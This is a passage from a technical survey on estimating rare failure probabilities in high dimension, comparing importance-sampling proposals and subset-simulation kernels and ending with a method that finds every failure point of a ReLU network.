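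Gradients may also require many extra calls or be unavailable. With 784 inputs and 1,000 samples per round, computing them adds about 2,000 calls to each round if backpropagation is possible, but 784,000 if the simulator returns only a score. The financial model in the earlier tests has no useful gradient because its score counts how many terms pass a limit.

### Proposals on direction and radius

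Another family of proposals uses the thin shell directly. It writes an input as x = r · a, where r is the distance from the origin and a is a vector of length 1, and chooses a separate distribution for each. The direction follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to

exp(κ μ·a)

Here μ is the preferred direction and κ controls how strongly the draws gather around it. The radius follows a Nakagami distribution, with density proportional to

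r^(2m−1) · exp(−m r²/Ω)

With κ = 0, m = d/2 and Ω = d, the family gives exactly the standard Gaussian. It can therefore turn draws toward failure while keeping them on the shell. In the half-space example the turn is slight, because a failing input has a component of about 5 along u and a length of about 28. A κ of around 140 gives draws whose component along u averages about 5.

One component has d + 2 free parameters, so the number of parameters grows linearly with d, as it does for projection on the mean. The family also suits some failures that depend on every direction. For example, if a system fails when the length of x exceeds a limit, the proposal only has to change the distribution of r.

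For several failure regions, users usually choose a mixture of such components and must specify how many. Demange-Chryst and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a problem with 100 inputs that fails beyond any of four flat boundaries, with p = 9.3 × 10⁻⁴. With three components, the method reached its maximum number of rounds in every run and had a coefficient of variation of 990%. With four, one for each region, the coefficient of variation was still 31%, worse than plain sampling with the same 50,000 calls, because some runs greatly overestimated p. Adding a fifth, spare component reduced it to 7.6%.

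### Heavier tails for the radius

Gao and Karniadakis start from the same family in their safe cross-entropy method. For the heavy-tailed part of the proposal, they replace the Nakagami distribution of the radius r with an inverse Nakagami distribution, whose density falls off like a power of r. They also prune unnecessary components, as described earlier.

Gao and Karniadakis tested the effect of dimension using two half-spaces on opposite sides of the origin, with p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. With two inputs and 1,000 draws per round, the safe method had a coefficient of variation of 4.7% and took 3 rounds on average. The version without pruning or heavy tails, using two components, had a coefficient of variation of 24% and took 4.9 rounds. They then raised the number of inputs from 2 to 20, with 2,000 draws per round, and found that their method's performance hardly depended on dimension.

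That range provides little evidence about problems with hundreds of inputs, and their two engineering examples have only 10. One is an oscillator under a random load, and the other is a heated plate whose conductivity varies from place to place. They summarized the conductivity with 10 Gaussian variables before sampling, so the method was not tested at the dimension of the original field. On the plate, with p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, the safe method's coefficient of variation was 3.5%. A single component without the new features did almost as well, at 4.4%, while three such components gave 30%. Most of the safe method's advantage there seems to come from not having too many components.

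Gao and Karniadakis acknowledge that a heavy-tailed radius offers little benefit in high dimension. In the half-space example, failing inputs lie on almost the same shell as all the others, so sampling at much larger distances does not help. They make the tail lighter as d grows by setting its parameter m to √d rounded up. At d = 784 the density falls like r⁻⁵⁷, so the tail is barely heavy, but the sampled radii still have a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 0.71 for the true shell. For high-dimensional problems they suggest combining the method with dimension reduction, which would have to provide most of the improvement.

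### Autoencoder proposals

Demange-Chryst and colleagues use a variational autoencoder as the proposal. One of its two neural networks compresses an input to a few hidden variables, and the other turns hidden variables back into a distribution over inputs. To sample, the method draws values of the hidden variables, and the second network turns each draw into a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each input variable. The proposal density is the average of 1,000 such Gaussian densities. It is easy to compute, so the importance weights are exact for this average.

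Training works as in the cross-entropy method, except that it fits the networks instead of computing weighted averages. The user chooses the number of hidden variables (two in the failure tests) but does not need to specify the number of failure regions. The method also learns the distribution of the hidden variables, which is a flexible mixture.

They compared this with the direction-and-radius mixtures on the problem with four boundaries and on an oscillator with a nonlinear spring. The oscillator has 200 random inputs and fails if it is too far to either side after two seconds, which happens with probability p = 4.28 × 10⁻⁴. Each result comes from 100 runs.

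| Proposal | Four boundaries, d = 100 | Oscillator, d = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5.3% with 40,000 calls | 8.7% with 30,000 calls |
| Direction and radius, 1 component | not tested | 2,317% with 200,000 calls |
| Direction and radius, 2 components | not tested | 3.7% with 40,000 calls |
| Direction and radius, 3 components | 990% with 200,000 calls | 2.5% with 40,000 calls |
| Direction and radius, 4 components | 31% with 50,000 calls | not tested |
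| Direction and radius, 5 components | 7.6% with 50,000 calls | not tested |

The autoencoder was never far wrong, while the mixtures ranged from excellent to useless depending on the number of components, which the user has to guess. On the oscillator, a mixture with enough components was clearly better than the autoencoder. However, failures in both problems are fairly common, so plain sampling would have had an error of 16% on the first problem with 40,000 calls and 28% on the second with 30,000.

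The tests in 100 and 200 dimensions are also weaker evidence about the effect of dimension than they appear. All four boundaries depend on just two quantities, the sum of the first 50 inputs and the sum of the last 50, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. Separately, Demange-Chryst and colleagues used autoencoders to sample from distributions that differ from the starting one in every coordinate. On the ten-dimensional target with two peaks, the autoencoder found both peaks in 72 runs out of 100, compared with 7 for the Gaussian mixture. With 20 inputs it usually gave a good approximation. But they warn that above 20 inputs the weights degenerate, and neither this method nor other adaptive methods of the kind will work very well.

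The difference is consistent with how weights collapse in high dimensions. When only two directions matter, the networks can leave the other 98 close to the true distribution. They still have to get those 98 right, because the second network outputs a variance for every input. If all the variances are off by the same fraction, a 12% error doubles the mean squared weight at d = 100, but a 4% error is enough for an MNIST image. Projection methods avoid this risk by fixing the variances at 1 in the directions that don't matter.

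### Normalizing flows that repel each other

A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions, usually neural networks, that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. Because each function is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of the result. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) pass several Gaussians through the same flow. The flow learns the overall shape of the failure region, and each Gaussian can cover a different part of it.

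The training objective has three parts. The relative entropy from target to proposal penalizes the proposal for missing regions that contain failures. The relative entropy in the opposite direction refines the fit where the proposal already draws samples. The third part rewards differences between the components, to stop several of them from settling on the same region. An invertible function doesn't change how distinguishable two distributions are, so this reward depends only on the original Gaussians and leaves the shared flow free to fit the target.

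The target changes during training from a smooth, flattened version of the failure region to a sharp one. In the early rounds, 30–50% of the draws come from a broad Cauchy distribution, used to search for regions the flow has missed, and this share later falls to 5–15%. The method doesn't need gradients of the score or a sample of known failures. The user doesn't need to know how many regions there are, but has to choose the number of components and several schedules, which Helal and Elvira advise tuning together.

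The recommended settings for training the flow are 100 draws per iteration and at least 1,000 iterations, so training takes at least 100,000 calls before the final estimate. Plain sampling reaches a 10% error with 100,000 calls at p = 10⁻³, so with these settings the flow needs fewer calls only for rarer failures. Helal and Elvira target probabilities from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ or lower, where the flow could save many calls.

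The method probably cannot handle image-sized inputs. Helal and Elvira describe more than 20 dimensions as high-dimensional, and the broad search distribution scales poorly because it draws each coordinate independently from a Cauchy distribution. With a scale of 1 and 784 coordinates, a typical draw would be about 900 from the origin, while the inputs that matter are about 28 from it, so the draws would find no failures that matter. A smaller scale would shorten the draws, but a few huge coordinates would still dominate them. A flow can also alter every coordinate, which lets it follow a curved failure region but gives it no built-in protection against small errors in hundreds of irrelevant directions.

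## How does dimension affect splitting?

Splitting only checks whether each sample passes a level, so it has no weights in which small mismatches across hundreds of inputs could multiply, as they do in importance sampling. In the ideal case, where each new sample is independent, the error depends only on p, the survival share, and the population size. Dimension can therefore affect the error only through the kernel, the random move that separates the copies.

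### Why a plain random walk slows down

The Metropolis–Hastings kernel proposes x′ = x + σW, with W standard Gaussian noise, and applies a density test before the level test, passing x′ with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)). The logarithm of that ratio is

−σ x·W − σ²|W|²/2

Both x and W have length close to √d. The first term varies around zero with a standard deviation of about σ√d, while the second is always negative and close to −σ²d/2. With σ = 0.3 and 784 inputs, the second term is about −35 and the first has a standard deviation of only 8.4, so the kernel rejects nearly every proposal. The step adds independent noise to every coordinate, which pushes the sample outward from the thin shell where the true distribution lies.

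The only remedy within this scheme is to shrink the step. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, cite a proof by Gelman, Roberts and Gilks that the best σ for a high-dimensional standard Gaussian is about 2.4/√d. The kernel then accepts 23% of its proposals. With this σ, the whole step is about 2.4 long at every d, while two unrelated inputs are √(2d) apart. A random walk needs about 1/σ² steps to move a distance of 1 in a given direction, so this number grows in proportion to d.

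Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, quote the corresponding efficiency as 0.331/d, so about 3d steps are equivalent to one independent sample. They also point out that if a proposal fails the density test, the kernel rejects it without running the system.

| Inputs | Share passing the density test at σ = 0.3 | Best σ | Steps per independent sample | Calls per independent sample |
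|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.76 | 30 | 7 |
| 784 | 0.003% | 0.086 | 2,400 | 550 |
| 3,072 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.043 | 9,300 | 2,200 |
| 150,528 | 10⁻⁷²⁹ | 0.0062 | 450,000 | 110,000 |

These figures are for the full Gaussian, and the level test adds rejections, but they show roughly where the plain walk stops being useful. Replacing one sample at a time on the half-space with p = 10⁻⁶ takes about 19,200 replacements. At 550 calls each, that is about 11 million calls, fewer than the 100 million that plain sampling needs. With 150,528 inputs, the total is about 2 billion calls, so plain sampling is better.

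### A move that stays on the shell

The outward push has a simple cure, which is to shrink x before adding the noise:

x′ = ax + √(1 − a²) z

Here z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and a is a number between 0 and 1. This is Walter's move with a = 1/√(1 + σ²), so σ = 0.3 corresponds to a = 0.958. Because the move preserves the Gaussian exactly, it needs no density test, and the kernel rejects x′ only if its score is below the level. Papaioannou and colleagues call it conditional sampling, and statisticians know it as the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move. With 784 inputs and a = 0.958, one step is about 8 long, compared with 2.4 for the best plain walk.

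In the half-space example the score depends only on t = u·x. Taking the product of u with both sides of the move gives

t′ = at + √(1 − a²) ζ, where ζ = u·z

Since u has length 1, ζ is a single standard Gaussian number in any dimension. The level test depends only on t′. Suppose one run has 10 inputs and another has 1,000,000, and both start with the same values of t and draw the same values of ζ. Both runs then accept the same steps, set the same levels and return the same estimate. The estimate therefore has the same distribution in both dimensions, for any number of samples.

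The argument extends to any system whose score depends only on r fixed directions. Projecting the move onto those directions gives the same move in r dimensions, and the remaining d − r coordinates never affect a decision. The score must meet this condition at every level, which is stricter than requiring only the failure region to have intrinsic dimension r. A score that responds to irrelevant inputs well below failure can slow the early levels.

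### Moving each coordinate separately

Au and Beck had solved the same problem differently in 2001, in the original subset simulation paper. Their modified Metropolis algorithm proposes a new value for each coordinate near the old one and accepts it with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(old)), where φ is the one-dimensional Gaussian density. If the new value is rejected, that coordinate keeps its old value.

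Each density test now involves only one coordinate, so its acceptance rate does not depend on d. With proposals of standard deviation 1, about 70% of the coordinates change at every step. The method requires independent inputs, which the conversion to Gaussian space provides.

Au and Patelli, in *Rare Event Simulation in Finite-Infinite Dimensional Space*, showed how the two kernels are related. They wrote each input as a scaled sum of many hidden Gaussian variables and applied the coordinate-by-coordinate algorithm to those variables. As the number of hidden variables grows, the many small changes add up to a Gaussian change, and the algorithm becomes the direct move, x′ = ax + √(1 − a²) z. Here a depends only on the proposal distribution, and a proposal standard deviation of 1 gives a = 0.775. Gaussian and uniform proposals cannot give a value below about 0.6, but someone using the direct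 move can choose any value.

Papaioannou and colleagues compared the two kernels on half-spaces with p = 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, using 1,000 samples per level and 500 runs. The direct move, with a = 0.8, had a smaller error when there were few inputs, but above five inputs the errors were similar. By Au and Patelli's formula, the two kernels were taking steps of almost the same size, which explains the similar errors.

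Papaioannou and colleagues also tested redrawing the whole proposal until it passes the density test. This avoids repeated samples but does not preserve the true distribution. The estimates were biased, and the bias tended to grow with the number of inputs.

Tests in higher dimensions agree with the theory. Zuev ran subset simulation 100 times on a half-space with 1,000 inputs, using 3,000 samples per level. The average estimates nearly matched the exact values down to probabilities of about 10⁻¹⁰. Proppe applied the coordinate-by-coordinate kernel to an oscillator with 1,500 inputs and found that the level test accepted about the same share of steps as in low-dimensional problems.

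### When failure depends on many directions

A large intrinsic dimension need not cause trouble. Suppose a system fails when the length of x exceeds a limit, so that all d directions matter. For large d, the rescaled squared length R = (|x|² − d)/√(2d) is close to a standard Gaussian, and one step of the move turns it into approximately

R′ = a²R + √(1 − a⁴) ζ

with ζ again a standard Gaussian number. This is the half-space chain with a² in place of a, and d has dropped out.

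Zuev and colleagues tuned the coordinate-by-coordinate kernel on both problems, each with 1,000 inputs. At the higher levels, the best proposal standard deviation settled near 0.4 for the half-space and 0.3 for the length problem, which correspond to a = 0.940 and a = 0.963. The square of 0.963 is 0.928, close to the half-space value of 0.940, as the formula for R′ predicts.

Scores that vary more sharply need smaller steps. If the score is a product of k different inputs, one step multiplies its expected value by aᵏ. To keep aᵏ fixed as k grows, 1 − a has to shrink like 1/k, and the number of steps grows like k. If k grows with d, the amount of computation does too, even though the move preserves the Gaussian exactly.

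### Narrow and curved regions

Narrow regions are harder for a different reason, which is that a step can leave them in many directions. Suppose a system with 784 inputs fails only when every input lies between −2.38 and 2.38. This also has probability 10⁻⁶, but the region has 1,568 walls, and a step can leave through any of them. From a typical failing input, a step with a = 0.958 stays inside about 1% of the time, compared with 47% for the half-space. Keeping 40% of steps inside requires σ of about 0.06 instead of 0.3, and a random walk with steps one-fifth the size needs about 25 times as many to cover the same distance.

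The kernel slows mainly because the region is thin compared with a step, which can happen even in two dimensions, rather than because there are many inputs. With 10 inputs, the box of the same probability runs from −0.32 to 0.32, and the same step again stays inside about 1% of the time. With 150,528 inputs, it stays inside about 0.2% of the time.

Curvature often has this effect, because a strongly curved boundary can leave little room in some directions and plenty in others. Papaioannou and colleagues therefore let the step size vary by coordinate. Their adaptive kernel measures the spread of each coordinate among the survivors. A coordinate with a small spread probably affects the score strongly, so the kernel sets its *a* close to 1. A coordinate with no influence gets an *a* near 0 and is redrawn almost from scratch. After every batch of chains, the kernel also scales all the steps together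 to keep acceptance near 44%.

Papaioannou and colleagues tested adaptive kernels with 100 inputs on a boundary that curves in the direction of two of them. The adaptive kernels had smaller errors than the fixed kernel with a = 0.8, and the advantage of separate step sizes grew with the curvature. But when all the inputs have similar influence, the measured spreads mostly add noise, and they recommend a common step size.

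Separate step sizes help only if the narrow directions line up with the input axes. A version that uses the survivors' full covariance matrix can handle other orientations. But with 1,000 samples and a survival share of one tenth, it must estimate that matrix from 100 survivors, and Papaioannou and colleagues consider it suitable mostly for low or moderate dimension. The cross-entropy method has the same difficulty with its covariance matrix, but a poorly fitted proposal makes its weights uneven, while a poorly chosen step makes splitting slower.

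Another of their tests is weaker evidence about problems with many important directions than it seems. It models a one-dimensional bar whose stiffness varies rapidly along its length and is described by 200 inputs, many of which have considerable influence. The adaptive kernel again did best. But the displacement at the end of the bar is a weighted average of the inverse of the stiffness, and the stiffness varies by only about 10%. The score is therefore nearly linear in the 200 inputs, which makes the failure region close to a half-space.

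### Copies that stay close to their parents

A kernel can have a good acceptance rate and still leave the population less varied than its size suggests. Beck and Zuev's correlation factor γ of about 3 means that 1,000 samples at a level give about the same precision as 250 independent ones. γ is based on the correlation between successive states in whether they pass the next level. It does not measure how far the samples have moved in directions that have not yet affected the score.

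In those directions, each accepted step multiplies the correlation with the parent by a. In subset simulation on the half-space with a = 0.958, about 22 steps separate a typical failing sample from its original ancestor. The kernel accepts about 14 of them, which leaves a correlation of about 0.5. In the one-at-a-time version, the remaining correlation is almost zero with 20 steps per replacement and about 0.15 with five. Proppe found five steps a good compromise between accuracy and the number of calls on low-dimensional tests.

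For the half-space, this inherited noise is harmless because the other 783 directions never affect whether a sample fails. It matters if, say, a direction that was irrelevant at the third level determines which samples fail at the sixth, because the samples are then concentrated in that direction around the few ancestors that survived.

The usual error formula does not capture this well. Zuev and colleagues note that it treats different chains as uncorrelated, although their starting points may be dependent. Papaioannou and colleagues say that the formula that also treats the levels as independent usually underestimates the true error. Past some point, changing the step size no longer helps and only taking more steps does, which requires more calls. The number of steps needed for image classifiers has to come from tests on the classifiers themselves.

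Step size matters less when the problem is easy. At p = 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 samples per level, Zuev and colleagues found that the best step sizes reduced the coefficient of variation to about 80% of its value with untuned steps of standard deviation 1, so the same accuracy takes about a third fewer calls. Finding the exact optimum takes a lot of computation, but the error hardly changes within the 30% to 50% acceptance range that Beck and Zuev suggest.

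### What gradients add

A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, because many steps cancel out. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) replaces the random walk with Hamiltonian moves, which give each sample a random velocity and follow a smooth path to an endpoint that is then accepted or rejected. In a narrow region that forces steps to be five times smaller, a path that keeps its direction needs about five times as many steps, while a random walk needs about 25 times as many. The extra calls needed to compute gradients offset part of this saving.

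The gradient of the input density alone adds nothing new. For a standard Gaussian, the exact path from x with velocity v is

x cos θ + v sin θ

where θ increases with time. This is the earlier move with a = cos θ. Any improvement has to come from the gradient of the score, which can turn the path before it drops below the level.

A hard level has no useful gradient, so a path would run through the boundary and the kernel would reject the endpoint. A smooth version, such as Φ((s(x) − L)/τ) for a level L and a smoothing width τ, starts to fall as the score drops toward L, and its gradient pushes the path back.

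A small smoothing parameter τ makes the push sudden, so the computer needs finer steps and more gradient evaluations to follow the path accurately. A large τ lets in samples that are below the level, which the algorithm has to correct for with weights between stages, as sequential Monte Carlo does.

### A software benchmark with 200 inputs

*High dimensional Subset simulation*, from the documentation of JuliaUQ's uncertainty quantification software, compares three variants of subset simulation. The first uses a Metropolis kernel, the second uses the move x′ = ax + √(1 − a²) z with a fixed step, and the third uses an adaptive version of that move. The system fails when the sum of 200 standard Gaussian inputs exceeds a threshold. Each variant ran 100 times at each of a series of decreasing target probabilities, with 2,000 samples per level and a survival share of 0.1.

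The spread of the estimates increased as the target probability fell, as the theory of splitting predicts. It was larger for the Metropolis variant than for the other two. This supports using the newer move, but the settings may explain part of the difference. The Metropolis proposals were uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, which in high dimension is equivalent to noise of standard deviation 0.26 per step, while the fixed variant used a standard deviation of 0.5. Papaioannou and colleagues compared two kernels with steps of similar size and found little difference above five inputs.

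The benchmark is also a half-space. It can reveal a faulty kernel or a badly chosen step, but dimension will not affect a correct kernel on this problem.

### Is subset simulation independent of dimension?

Engineers often describe subset simulation as free of the curse of dimensionality. Au and Patelli make this claim for the coordinate-by-coordinate kernel and add that experience suggests it may work even better with more inputs. However, *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS software package, warns that a large number of inputs can affect the method indirectly if it uses the traditional Metropolis–Hastings kernel, and recommends Au and Beck's version instead.

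The claim is exactly true for the direct move if the score depends on a fixed set of directions and the probability, step size and number of steps stay the same. Adding irrelevant inputs then changes only the computation per call. The claim is approximately true for some scores that depend on every input, such as the length of x, because their behavior stabilizes as d grows.

The number of kernel steps needed per sample grows with dimension for a plain random walk, and it can grow for any of these kernels if new inputs make the score vary more sharply or the failure region thinner. A finer time step in an earthquake simulation adds inputs but barely changes the physical response, so the same number of steps is plausibly enough there. A larger image comes with a different classifier, whose failure region may have a different shape, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the same number of steps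 will be enough. A practical check is to repeat the run with twice as many steps per sample. If the average estimate changes by more than its random error, the copies had not moved far enough in the original run. If the estimates agree, that is weaker evidence that the copies moved far enough, because both runs may have missed the same part of the failure region.

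## What must each method know about the failure region?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that already covers the regions where failures occur. Splitting can start without this coverage, but it needs a score that increases as samples approach those regions. If its requirement isn't met, either method can miss part of the failure region and still produce a small error estimate.

### The requirements side by side

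| | Importance sampling | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Location of failures | The proposal must send enough draws to every important failure region | No prior knowledge, but early populations must include samples on the way to every important region |
| Input density | The user must be able to compute the true density and the proposal density at each draw | The kernel must preserve the true distribution, for which a density known up to a constant factor is enough |
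| Score | Unnecessary once the proposal is fixed, but the cross-entropy method needs one to find it | Necessary at every level, though only the order of the scores matters |
| Gradients | Helpful for finding the most probable failure points | Optional |
| Main choices | Family of proposals, number of components | Population size, kernel, step size |

Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021) note in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* that importance sampling can greatly reduce the variance but requires a lot of information about both the failure region and the input distribution. Splitting needs less information about the distribution. A Metropolis–Hastings kernel uses only ratios of densities, so an unknown constant factor in the density cancels, whereas in importance sampling it would multiply the estimate.

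Splitting also does not depend on the size of the scores. Replacing every score s with s³ leaves a run unchanged, because the same samples pass each level and zero stays at zero. The improved cross-entropy method and gradient-based kernels do depend on size, since both smooth the threshold.

### When the system reports only pass or fail

If the output is only pass or fail, all safe inputs have the same score. Splitting and the cross-entropy method then can't select the highest-scoring tenth of samples to set a level below failure, so both are limited to plain sampling until they find a failure.

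Importance sampling with a fixed proposal needs only one pass-or-fail check per draw, because its estimate uses only the weights of the draws that fail. The method of Wang, Katsevich and Tong, for example, works this way. But the user must first find the most probable failure point and the curvature of the boundary there, which is hard to do from pass-or-fail results.

Another option is to construct a score by drawing inputs from a wider distribution, where failures are more common, and training a classifier to separate the failing inputs from the safe ones. In the half-space example with p = 10⁻⁶, doubling the standard deviation of the inputs raises the share that fails to 0.9%. The classifier's continuous output can serve as the score for splitting, as long as the last level still checks for real failure. However, the classifier can only lead samples toward kinds of failure that were in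 its training data.

### Two failure regions and one proposal

Suppose a system fails when u·x ≥ 4 or u·x ≤ −4.2, where u again has length 1. The nearer half-space has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the farther one 1.33 × 10⁻⁵, so p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. A user who knows only about the nearer half-space centers a standard Gaussian on its most probable failure point, 4u.

With 1,000 draws, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 30% too low, with an apparent error of 7%. Repeat runs would not reveal the mistake, as in the earlier case with two equally distant regions, because each draw has only about a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of landing in the farther region. If the user instead knows only about the farther region, the estimate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the true value.

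*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. The system fails beyond b on one side or beyond kb on the other, and the proposal is centered at b. If k is less than 3, the true squared relative error of a draw grows exponentially as b increases. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially in b, the estimate is very probably close to the probability of the region beyond b alone, and the observed error stays small. The problem is worst when k is below 1, because the missed region is then more probable than the sampled one. When k is above 3, the missed region is so improbable that its enormous weights add little to the variance.

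If the user knows about both regions, a proposal that centers half its draws on each region's most probable failure point reaches a 10% error with about 550 draws, compared with 450 for the nearer region alone.

A common safeguard against unknown failure regions is a defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws from the true distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents an extremely large variance. In this example, however, only one draw in 750,000 would land in the missed region, so a run of 1,000 draws would almost certainly still miss it. Reaching a 10% error would take about 6.6 million draws, three times as many as plain sampling.

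### How splitting keeps both regions

For splitting, let the score be the larger of u·x − 4 and −u·x − 4.2. The user doesn't need to know that there are two failure regions, because the first samples fall on both sides of the origin. With a survival share of one tenth, the first level keeps inputs with u·x above 1.55 or below −1.75. About 40% of these survivors are on the negative side, where the failure region is farther from the origin. That share falls to 36%, 33% and 30% at the next three levels, and it is 30% among the final failures, which is the correct share.

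The kernel cannot correct these proportions if they go wrong. After the first level, crossing from one side to the other at the usual step size (a = 0.958) would take a move of more than 11 standard deviations, so each side depends on its own survivors. With 1,000 samples per level, 100 survive, and the chance of losing the farther side is below one in a million if the copies become independent of their parents. With 50 samples per level, five survive, and about 40% of runs lose the farther side by the fourth level.

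Losing a side affects splitting less than importance sampling here. The fraction recorded at the first level counts both sides, so if one side then disappears, the estimate assigns its probability to the other. The true failure probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. A run that loses the farther side at the first level gives about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one that loses the nearer side gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. These errors are small because samples on the two sides had similar chances of reaching failure. However, the surviving samples show only one of the two ways the system can fail.

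Breitung's *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) tests a system with four equally probable failure regions. The system has two inputs and fails when the absolute value of their product is large enough. With 500 samples per level, subset simulation found all four regions in nine of 50 runs, three in 29, two in 11 and only one in the remaining run. Breitung warned that missing some regions could lead to systematic underestimates of the failure probability.

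In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect ran a nearly identical problem 10,000 times. The average estimate was slightly too high, at 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶, so missing regions does not make the estimates too low on average in this symmetric case.

### When the score leads the wrong way

Losing a region does much more harm when the samples on the way to it score low at first. Breitung constructed a two-input example that fails when x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5. The region at x₁ ≥ 4 holds 99% of the failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each input has its own score, and the overall score is the larger of the two. Near the origin, the x₂ score rises ten times as fast as the x₁ score. The x₂ score rises more slowly once x₂ passes 2, while the x₁ score rises faster once x₁ passes 3.5.

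The problem appears at a score of −0.3. An input reaches this score if x₂ ≥ 2, which has probability 2.3%, or if x₁ ≥ 3.7, which has probability 0.011%, so only about one survivor in 200 is near the main failure region. But 29% of the inputs with x₁ ≥ 3.7 fail, compared with one in 80,000 of those with x₂ ≥ 2. A population with a few hundred survivors can easily lose all its samples with x₁ ≥ 3.7, and its estimate is then about 100 times too low.

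Kanjilal and Bect also ran this case 10,000 times, with a survival share of one fifth. Most runs grossly underestimated p, and the average was about right only because a few runs gave very high estimates. The last column below comes from the formula for plain sampling.

| Samples per level | Average number of calls | Coefficient of variation, subset simulation | Plain sampling with the same calls |
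|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,527 | 290% | 263% |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 192% | 193% |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 92% | 103% |

Subset simulation was no better than plain sampling here, even though the problem has only two inputs. The main region enters the estimate only if some early samples happen to have an unusually large x₁, and splitting does little to make that more likely.

In another of Breitung's cases, one of the two inputs is Gaussian up to 3.5 and beyond that follows a Pareto distribution, which falls off much more slowly. The score rises fastest along the other input, and the samples moved that way. By the formulas given, the failures in that direction have a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹, while those in the heavy tail have about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The samples near the origin don't show that this tail is heavy.

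### Component scores on different scales

The same failure region can have many different scores. Breitung gives the example of a system that fails when x₁ > 5 or x₂ < −4, so p is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With linear component scores, subset simulation gave roughly the right answer. When Breitung replaced the score for x₂ with a logistic curve that crosses zero at the same point, the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundredth of the true value.

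The printed formula should not have this effect. Near the origin, it gives component scores of −0.5 for x₂ and −5 for x₁. The larger score counts, so x₂ determines the order from the start and leads the samples to the right region. The calculation probably used a different scale. Multiplying the logistic curve by 20 makes its score near the origin −10, so x₁ determines the order instead. Only about one in 650 survivors of the first level is then on the way to the main region, and most runs of ordinary size would lose it.

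Breitung's general point therefore holds, even though splitting uses only the order of the scores. Transforming the overall score keeps the order, but transforming one component before taking the maximum can change it. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues study this problem for engineering systems, whose component scores may be linear, exponential or scaled. Dividing each response by its own limit, as Beck and Zuev do, at least puts the components on a common scale.

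Breitung accepts that enough samples would solve all of these cases, but objects that users cannot tell when they need more. He recommends using subset simulation only when another method can confirm the result. The OpenTURNS documentation repeats the warning that the method can fail for some shapes of failure surface.

One remedy is to reserve part of the population for each direction. Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space into bins, each a set of directions from the origin, and give each bin its own sequence of thresholds. In the piecewise-linear case, with 4,000 samples per level, bins that separated the two regions gave a coefficient of variation of 40% with about 38,000 calls, compared with 91% for plain sampling. Bins that grouped the main region with half of the smaller one gave 96%, no better than ordinary subset simulation.

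The user therefore has to know roughly where the regions are, which splitting was supposed to make unnecessary. Using one bin for every combination of input signs avoids having to choose the bins, but 784 inputs would give 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) and later niching methods are also designed to stop populations from getting stuck in one region.

### Finding every failure point of a network

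Importance sampling needs a list of failure points. Adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that fool a classifier, can find such points but cannot show that the list is complete. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) find the points and show that the list is complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

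Such a network is linear as long as no unit switches between on and off. Bai and colleagues represent each unit's state by a variable that is 0 or 1 and add a few linear constraints that tie it to the unit's input and output. Finding the nearest failing input then becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimization over both continuous and whole-number variables, which standard software can solve. For standard Gaussian inputs, their procedure is:

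1. Find the failing input a that is nearest to the origin.
2. Exclude the half-space a·x ≥ |a|², which lies beyond the flat surface through a at right angles to the line from the origin.
3. Find the nearest failing input among those that remain, and exclude its half-space too.
4. Stop when the solver shows that no failing inputs remain.

The results are the dominating points, and the proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians centered on them. Within the half-space of a point a, the weight under that point's Gaussian is at most exp(−|a|²/2), which is its value at a. Every failing input lies in at least one of these half-spaces, so its weight under a mixture of r Gaussians is at most r times the largest of these values. Step 4 thus proves that the proposal covers the whole failure region, which sampling cannot prove.

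Bai and colleagues first tested this on networks and random forests with two inputs. For a failure set with two separate parts, the procedure found two dominating points, as expected. They also compared the mixture with a uniform proposal on a set with one part, using 50,000 draws per estimate. As failure got rarer, the mixture's relative error doubled for the random forest and quadrupled for the network, while the uniform proposal's rose about eightfold and elevenfold, respectively.

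A more realistic test used two models that classify telescope data with 10 features as gamma rays or background. Bai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to an input that both models had classified correctly and estimated the chance of a wrong label. A random forest of 10 trees had 53 dominating points, and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units had 217. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. Narrow intervals are more reliable evidence of accuracy here than usual because the list of dominating points is complete.

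Covering so many points can take extra draws. If one of 217 points accounted for nearly all of p, only one draw in 217 would come from its Gaussian, and an estimate that otherwise needs 540 draws could need around 140,000.

The larger obstacle is the search, which requires the network's weights. It also uses one 0-or-1 variable per unit, so solving the program can take exponentially longer as the network grows. More inputs can mean many more points, as with the 784-input digit classifier from the first section.

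### Learning the failure region

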